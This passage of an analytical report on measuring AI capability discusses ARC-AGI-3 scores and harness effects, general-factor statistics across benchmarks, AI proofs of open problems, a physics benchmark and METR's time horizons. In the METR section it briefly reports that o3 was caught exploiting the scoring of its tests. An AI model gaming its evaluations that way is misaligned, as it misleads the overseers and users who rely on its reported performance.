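To score 100 percent, a system therefore has to complete every game and keep up with the typical successful player throughout, which is much more than an average person achieves. A system as good as the average tester would score about 48 percent on the public games, so anyone who took 100 percent as the human level would wrongly conclude that it was far behind people.

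The 48 percent may understate what people can do. Many testers seem to have given up early. They could continue for about 20 minutes, but across all the candidate games the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for the median successful one. Testers also had no financial reason to save actions, since the bonus depended only on completing the game.

### From 0.43 to 99.9 percent

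At ARC-AGI-3's release in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 percent for Anthropic's new model. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores.

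Most of these figures come from the foundation's standard harness, which gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The higher scores for OpenAI's models come from what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter harness, which also uses OpenAI's features for managing memory.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | standard | semi-private | 0.43% |
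| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's memory features | public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | standard | semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard | semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's memory features | semi-private | 99.9% |

Comparisons across rows can mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Sol played the public games, which are easier, and used different software. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists 99.9 percent next to 7.8 percent for Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol, which is still a large rise.

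That article's headline is exaggerated, though. Sol had the same two memory features and scored only 38.3 percent, even though its games were easier. If the harness alone had produced Astra's 99.9 percent, it should have raised Sol's score far more. Astra scored far higher than Sol with either harness.

### What the harness changed

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score because the model had done well at other games, including a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after its training data ended. Two features of the official harness explained much of the difference.

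Models like Sol reason privately before they act, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than 42 pictures. In one public game, people need about 50 actions for the sixth level alone, so a model playing that level would no longer see its start by the end of it.

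OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps Sol's private reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, with both harnesses. The costs are for the whole set of games.

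| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

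The effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra with the adapter and effort set to "none" scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort without the adapter, and cost less. The 99.9 percent is the best of six results, but the lowest was 96.7 percent, so reporting the best one matters little.

In the standard results, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort, and ARC Prize does not explain why. Without private reasoning, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons privately and loses the result. If so, the adapter's 61-point gain at "none" would come mostly from how it preserves the history, since there would be little private reasoning to save. Nobody seems to have tested either setting separately on Astra.

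### Did the early tests miss an ability?

Before OpenAI published its findings, ARC Prize had read 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed the failures to the models. Opus often identified what an action did but not how to use it. It completed the first level of the game ka59 while wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport its character, and it never recovered on the second level, which required pushing and matching shapes. GPT-5.5 would mention the right idea and then move on to others. In a game about mirror images, it identified the reflection but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

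A player that loses its train of thought after every move might well behave as GPT-5.5 did. The harness therefore probably caused some of the failures that the analysis attributed to the model. This is less clear for Opus. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether the foundation had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. Losing the train of thought also explains drifting better than it explains a confident false theory.

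Results with more elaborate harnesses give further evidence of hidden ability. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 50.2 percent for GPT-5.5 and 85.1 percent for Sol on the public games, using a harness in which the AI builds and remembers a working model of each game. *Schema* (2026) has models write and check a program of the game's rules. It concludes that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to apply their knowledge.

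These results are harder to interpret than OpenAI's, because a harness that prescribes a good method for learning games contributes some of the intelligence. Its designers can also study the public games while they build it. ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100 percent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, much like the lookup table in Block's argument. Its official leaderboard therefore never uses them.

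Researchers built harnesses while they had access to three public games, and the foundation then tested them on the others with Claude Opus 4.6. One harness raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0 on BP35. Neither game was among those three, so the harness carried over to one unseen game but not the other. The technical report nevertheless cites the result as evidence that such harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. The TR87 result shows that a model can score 0 on a game despite having the ability to solve nearly all of it.

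So the scores below 1 percent in early 2026 were partly a failure to detect an ability that models already had, though one narrower than general intelligence. The scores also partly reflected a real shortfall, since even with its memory intact, Sol scored below the estimated human average on the public games.

### Is memory part of the player?

According to The Decoder, Chollet rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. Companies may then use different settings, which makes comparisons between models less equal, but Chollet finds this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

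By that standard OpenAI's harness is legitimate. The two settings contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. The comparison with people supports it too, since nobody erased the testers' thoughts after each move. The testers had no notepad or programming tools, and this harness did not give Astra programming tools either. (ARC Prize tried that separately. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a path and others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols.)

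The argument for the standard harness is that it does allow a memory, which the model has to manage itself. Astra could carry forward any notes it chose, and it developed a shorthand for them, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, what the player was carrying and its direction. ARC Prize still uses this harness to compare models under equal conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. On this view, the 37-point gap between 62.7 and 99.9 percent measures a real weakness in deciding what to write down.

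Both can be true, because the two harnesses measure different things. The adapter result is the better guide to whether a complete AI system can learn these games, and the fairer comparison with a person. The standard result measures how well a system plays when it remembers only what is in its notes, a limit the human testers never faced. People would probably also play much worse under that limit, but without human results nobody knows how much worse.

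### Has the format become familiar?

If developers taught models the style of ARC-AGI-1 and 2, they could have done the same for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation released three preview games in July 2025 and 25 public ones in March 2026, together with hundreds of human replays. People and programs have played the public games about a million times. A computer can check whether a player has won, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model to win them. The technical report describes such training as a way to raise the score without improving performance in any other domain.

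There is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way, and no good evidence against it. OpenAI states that the changes to the harness, the software around the model, do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this statement does not cover the model's training. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not discuss the training data.

Training cutoff dates provide some indirect evidence. *Schema* reports that in the official harness, models whose training data ended before the games' public release scored at most 30 percent. Training on the released games therefore can't explain the rise from below 1 to about 30 percent, although training on the preview games might have helped a little. Astra's further rise could reflect greater ability, familiarity with the format or both.

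A model might learn from practice that the first level is a tutorial, that it should try every key once and that a strip of colour along the edge may be a counter. It would still have to discover the rules of each private game, which the designers based on largely different mechanics. Many of the human testers must also have played video games with keys, levels and hidden rules. Practice on similar games is therefore unlikely to fully explain a nearly perfect score on 55 hidden games. However, such practice could mean that Astra would learn much less efficiently in a setting that doesn't look like a game.

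### Progress, but not AGI

In spring 2026, Semafor reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize took the same view of Astra's results, calling them a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It added that it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and that it had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI.

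Its main reason is that the test is narrow. The games have fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. Much human work has none of these features. A person who starts a business, for example, has to decide what counts as success and may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and 135 small games cover very few of those skills.

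This reason is sound, but it differs from the evidence the foundation offered earlier. When the foundation released the human data, it said AGI had not arrived and called the dataset "the receipt", because people could learn the games and AI systems could not. Astra has since closed that gap on the semi-private games, so the claim that AGI has not arrived now depends on abilities that ARC-AGI-3 does not test.

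Chollet's broader criterion, from December 2024, is that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is therefore looking for its next test, and is considering open-ended innovation and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves. The criterion guards against declaring that AGI has been achieved after a single benchmark, but it is difficult to apply because a failure to find such a task may only show that the designers ran out of ideas. A single odd blind spot would also be enough to deny that a system is AGI, however capable it is otherwise.

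Before the launch, ARC Prize wrongly expected that action efficiency would continue to separate people from AI, because even a model that solved a game would need many more actions to explore it. Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now says that systems that search by brute force still waste actions, but that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once it has understood how a game works.

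The comparison is strict on the model in one respect, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. In other respects it favours the model. The testers earned nothing extra for saving actions, and they may have pressed keys just to see what happened. The score also counts only actions, although the technical report names time and computation as other possible measures of efficiency. Astra overtook people on actions, but its best run cost about $342 per game, about 27 times the roughly $13 per game attempted that ARC Prize paid its testers before bonuses.

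## Statistics across many tests: a general factor and ability profiles

A person who does well on one kind of mental test usually does well on others, so an employer can use a short test to help predict performance on work the test doesn't cover. If AI models follow the same pattern, a few benchmarks could support conclusions about many untested tasks, and it would matter less that a test such as ARC-AGI-3 is narrow. Researchers look for the pattern by comparing the scores of many models on many benchmarks.

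### How one number can summarise many tests

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on very different tests are positively correlated, and proposed that a single ability, called general intelligence or g, contributes to all these scores. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation between human ability tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

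The usual summary is the first principal component, the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among test takers. If there are k tests, all equally variable, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component captures

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With four tests and a correlation of 0.90, the share is 3.7/4, or 92.5 percent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a share close to this, 92 percent, for a group of models whose scores on four benchmarks had a mean correlation of 0.90. The share depends on the number of tests as well as the correlation. Four uncorrelated tests still give 25 percent, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 62.5 percent with four tests but 55 percent with ten.

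A large first component can have more than one cause. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests would correlate even without a general factor if each drew on many small abilities and happened to share some of them with other tests.

A strong general factor also doesn't show how able the test takers are. If three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a language test and 30, 20 and 10 on a planning test, the correlation between the tests is perfect, although all three models are bad at planning. If every system scored close to 100 on everything, the remaining differences would be mostly noise, and the general factor could disappear even if the systems had reached AGI. A strong factor does support the prediction that a model that leads this group on one test will probably do well on the others, relative to the rest of the group.

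### The general factor in AI scores

Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They compared these on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, against 40 to 50 percent in people. (The formula above would give about 75 percent. Their method is stricter, because it sets aside variation that only some of the tests share.)

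Part of the difference between models and people comes from measurement. Models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds of questions per test, which reduces how much random error weakens the correlations. Among the six tests with at most 52 questions, the mean correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrower than those used for people, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

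Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired from training on similar material. Gignac and Szodorai had leaned towards achievement in an earlier paper. The result is from March 2024 data and is now mainly of historical interest, but newer data show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this as both strong evidence of a general capability and a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

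Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had scores on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component captured 90 percent of the variance. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond.

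| Release period | Models | Mean correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92 to 64 percent as specialisation. Laboratories had all been training larger models on more data, but then some concentrated on long reasoning, code or tool use.

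The last group has only four models, which is far too few to support this. A correlation of 0.43 from four models is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.98. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the preceding group, which destroys any real relationship between the tests. The first component still reached 64 percent or more in one out of twenty shuffles, and with four models chance would produce such a figure more often. Krakauer acknowledges that the usual significance test cannot be applied to the last group and calls the result suggestive.

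The fall could also occur without specialisation if the later models were more alike in ability. Suppose every score is shared ability plus random error with a variance of 1. If the variance of ability is 9, two tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, and the first component of four tests captures 92.5 percent. If the variance of ability drops to 1, the correlation is 0.5 and the share is 62.5 percent. Krakauer's data may show such a narrowing. On a scale from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models to 100 for the strongest, the second group includes Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58, while o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, in the last group, both score 100.

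Krakauer sees further evidence of specialisation in the scores that remain after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between the five tests are then negative, and the mean correlation is −0.24, which Krakauer takes to mean that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone would produce a mean of about −1/4. The five tests count almost equally, so each model's remainders add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. The individual pairs are more informative than the mean. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate positively after the subtraction, as do GSM8K and HumanEval, so there may be a modest difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

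### Other explanations for a common factor

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone would make benchmarks correlate. Epoch AI warns that correlations are therefore higher when the models span many years. Krakauer controlled for this by subtracting the score expected for each model's release date from its actual score. Release date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variation on each test. The first component of the remaining differences still captured 77 percent of their variation, down from 90 percent for the original scores, so general improvement over time accounts for only part of the factor.

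Model size is another possible explanation for the correlations between tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, examined 19 reasoning and language tasks on a public leaderboard. Adjusting for the number of parameters reduced the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also found a single factor with 72 percent of the shared variance, but a statistical model that takes size into account produced two large factors instead, with 41 and 36 percent. However, that model also rescaled the scores, stretching the differences near the top and bottom of each test. Rescaling alone produced almost the same two factors, so the rescaling rather than size seems to have split the dominant factor.

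Even a factor that closely followed model size could be real ability, because larger models may do better on many tests by learning more general skills. Adjusting for size removes this effect along with any spurious one, much as adjusting for years of schooling would remove some of the real differences in people's knowledge.

Laboratories also prepare their models for the same well-known tests. If the richest laboratories prepare most thoroughly for all of these tests, their models will lead on every one without having any general ability. Giving all models equal preparation should weaken a common factor that arises this way. After Zhang and colleagues gave all their models the same practice, the first component captured 86 percent of the variance, and 93 percent within a single family of models. They conclude that the smaller components in ordinary test results may reflect differences in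 preparation. Unequal preparation therefore seems to hide the common factor more than it creates it. But the largest of these models had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so size may explain much of the common factor that remained after equal practice.

None of these adjustments deals with the text that all models learn from. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look roughly the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can raise only that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want them all.

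In Epoch AI's own data, the first component explained about half of the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, was higher for models that were relatively strong at multi-step computer tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this second component. Because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Epoch AI considers this result weak evidence for the contingent world, in which work on one ability does little for the others.

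Epoch AI thinks a better test would be an unusual benchmark that no model has prepared for. If one ability underlies performance on all tests, scores on this benchmark should follow the general factor too. But outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a benchmark. GPT-6 Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same harness, although the two tie on Artificial Analysis's general index. However, this compares only two models, and the harness held Sol back. A convincing study would need many models of similar age and size, equal preparation, and a test unlike anything in their training, and none of the studies above combines all of these.

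### Epoch's single scale

Epoch AI nevertheless publishes a general score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks saturate quickly, so an old model and a new one often have no useful test in common. The method links them through models that took several tests, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

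where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. With α = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent.

Ho and colleagues estimated these numbers from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do and say they chose it for simplicity. The formula fits fairly well, explaining 81 percent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions suggest specialisation, since Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

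The good fit shows that the index is a convenient summary, but not that one ability produces the scores. Epoch AI reports a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them. Tests of distinct abilities should show a wider gap. Either models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, or the tests do not measure the abilities separately.

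Ho and colleagues also compared the index with an outside measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long people take to do them. The index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of this length. But both quantities rise over time, so a high figure was likely even if they had little else in common. The index's zero is the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, so no score on it marks human-level ability or AGI.

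### Predicting success on new questions

A model's average score does little to predict whether it will answer a particular question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict this by rating each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of particular fields. A rating of 0 means the question doesn't need the ability, and the top category is "5 or above". A language model assigns the ratings from written descriptions, and the researchers checked that its ratings agree with people's.

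They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and tested 15 language models on them. They estimated each model's ability on each scale from the level of demand at which it starts to fail. In their simplified example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts failure because the second demand exceeds the second ability. A single general score would suggest success, because the system's average ability is higher than the question's average demand.

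This approach avoids a weakness of factor analysis, whose results depend on which models and tests the researchers include. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study of language models found three factors and another only one. In Zhou and colleagues' method, adding models to the comparison does not change a model's estimated abilities. The method also accounts for preparation, since one scale rates how unusual a question is. A model that reasons well only on familiar kinds of question should do worse as this rating rises.

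Zhou and colleagues report that the ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learn directly from the text, especially on tasks and benchmarks left out when they built the predictor. This result is better evidence of transferable abilities than a correlation between total scores, because the prediction could have failed. But it covers questions put to language models, not months of work in a company.

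More questions of the same kind would not close this gap. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that success on a set of legal questions fits several descriptions equally well. The model may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about a supplied text, or at recognising patterns from familiar sources. These descriptions predict the same results on every question in the test but different results on a task that requires finding the current law.

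### Profiles and shared weaknesses

Since a correlation cannot reveal a weakness that all models share, several groups report a profile of abilities instead. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total of 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent across their ten domains. Both models did well in areas that depend on knowledge but had severe deficits elsewhere, above all in storing new long-term memories. Laboratories have since released much stronger models.

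The totals hide how scores vary across domains. A system that scores 57 percent in every domain gets the same total as one that scores 95 percent in six domains and zero in the other four. The first might be a mediocre assistant in most jobs, while the second could be excellent in some and useless in any that requires one of the missing abilities. The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth, and no measurement shows that memory storage matters exactly as much as hearing.

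More recent profiles show that AI systems can have both a strong common factor and a shared weakness. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the systems' profiles have broadly the same shape but different overall levels, with two Gemini 3 models highest. Their strongest abilities include factual and conceptual knowledge, language and social understanding, and their weakest include planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. Someone who looked only at the differences between these systems would find one dominant factor and could easily miss the weaknesses they share.

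### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework draws on research into human cognition, as does the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which Hendrycks and colleagues based their domains. Aguilera Briones objects that tests based on such research may measure something different in machines than in humans, and some evidence supports the objection.

Ilić and Gignac sorted their 12 tests into four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and expected four corresponding factors. The statistical model based on these groups produced impossible values. They instead found the general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with specialised knowledge. This is not conclusive, because reading and knowledge are hard to separate in people too. Ilić and Gignac had also classified HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation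 of a scene, as a test of reasoning. But its scores correlated at 0.95 with those on WinoGrande, which they had classified as reading, and at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests.

Speed is another doubtful case. A person's response time reflects how fluently and carefully they think, but Jo and Wilson observe that for most AI systems it depends largely on hardware, network delays and how many requests the computer is handling. A company could make its model faster by buying better chips. When a model sets its own amount of reasoning, that amount may be more informative, but it is a different quantity from speed. Zhou and colleagues regard processing speed and working memory as human categories that reveal little about AI systems, but consider reasoning and comprehension meaningful for both people and AI systems.

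Speed makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' total score, but an employer who uses the total to predict the quality of a system's work may not care about speed. Counting speed makes sense if the total is meant to describe how closely a machine resembles a well-educated adult, since a slow machine differs from one in that respect. A total meant to predict what the machine can do needs weights based on evidence about machines.

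Psychologists faced the same requirement with people. They trust a reasoning test partly because decades of studies have shown that its scores help to predict performance at school and at work. Those studies don't establish what a machine's score predicts, since people and machines can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, a person who repeats a long list of numbers backwards has to hold them in mind, while a language model can usually refer back to the list in its input. To find out whether models' scores predict their performance on other tasks, researchers would have to compare the two.

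## Open problems, long tasks and real work

A benchmark score is useful mainly for what it might predict about other work, which researchers can also study directly. Developers will find it much harder to prepare a model for a theorem that nobody has proved, a week-long software project, or whatever a colleague needs that afternoon.

### Problems nobody had solved

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation methods is extremely hard. On October 26, it released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

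No solutions to these problems existed, so none could have leaked into the training data. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the literature even favoured the wrong answer. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that involves choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed δ above zero. Researchers had relied on this assumption to show that many other problems are hard, and a model that merely repeated the prevailing view would have relied on it too.

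The grading also leaves little room for doubt. All three results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. People only have to confirm that the formal statement, which is far shorter than the proof, matches the original problem. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17.4 million lines before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

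At least one of the proofs seems to do more than combine published ideas, though solving an old problem that way would already be more than retrieval. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

The announcements don't reveal how many attempts failed. If a system has a 0.5 percent chance of solving each open problem and its developer tries 1,000 of them, the developer can expect to announce about five proofs, and outsiders never hear about the other 995 attempts. A system with a 50 percent chance would produce five proofs from about ten problems. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants help with a particular problem.

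The missing failures matter less if the question is whether a system can do such mathematics at all. A valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't be guessed like a multiple-choice answer, and mathematicians had been trying to find one for more than 160 years. People may have supplied some of the ideas, but not in every case. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm for Anthropic's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis without human input. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions open problems that agents solved for people with no formal mathematical expertise.

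These results are much weaker evidence of breadth. A proof checker lets developers reward a model in training for every correct proof, and lets the model discard wrong attempts while it searches. No comparable checker exists for negotiating a lease or deciding which product a company should make next. Mathematics is far broader than chess, but a system could be the best mathematician and still fall well short of general intelligence under all four definitions at the start of this report.

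### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

Chandra and colleagues made failures visible by reporting the result for every problem on a fixed list of 50. They asked experts in many areas of theoretical physics for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They did not reject problems that AI could solve, as Humanity's Last Exam did, so their results are a fairer guide to how often models fail.

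OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of $2.33. Without web access it solved 46, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers, so the models must have memorised a lot of the literature.

Memory was not enough, however. In one problem, the solver must calculate how long a certain kind of black hole takes to reach a milestone called the Page time. A published paper works this out for a five-dimensional spacetime, but the problem specifies four dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the paper and used its formulas unchanged. A correct solution requires new equations and a numerical method that handles singular points, where ordinary methods fail.

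The initial grading also understated Astra's ability. Chandra and colleagues marked several more of its answers wrong, then consulted the experts and found that Astra was right in each case and the experts' own solutions contained errors. Its one remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved and that involves some play on the wording.

With only 50 problems and one attempt at each, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 89 and 99.9 percent. Leakage is also possible, because some experts had used AI tools to work out their solutions. The main limit is that these are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. They had advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them.

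A physicist has to choose a theory and a question worth asking before doing such a calculation. In the researchers' experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related but easier problem when they get stuck, and they propose problems that focus on details people find uninteresting. The researchers could not quantify these impressions. They also wrote that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since solved two open problems in the field, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

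### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, the non-profit that caught o3 exploiting the scoring of its tests, has a scale for much longer tasks. The scale expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it using 170 tasks that mostly involve software.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful times of one hour and four hours give two hours. The model then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

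chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. Epoch AI's index uses the same kind of curve, but without human times.

METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50 percent horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 percent horizon as four hours. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, the two fit a curve with β = 1. On that curve, the model would succeed at 29 percent of tasks that take a person 40 hours, and would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is a low bar and that METR's graph therefore doesn't address reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99 percent horizon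 would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, though models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. As in Humanity's First Exam, the failures are concentrated on particular tasks, so repeated attempts often don't help.

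Human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. A rise in the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

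The human times are uncertain as well. METR's averages leave out people who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so METR's results are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do.

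### Running out of hard tasks

In early 2026 the horizons of the best models approached the length of METR's longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR could only put Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

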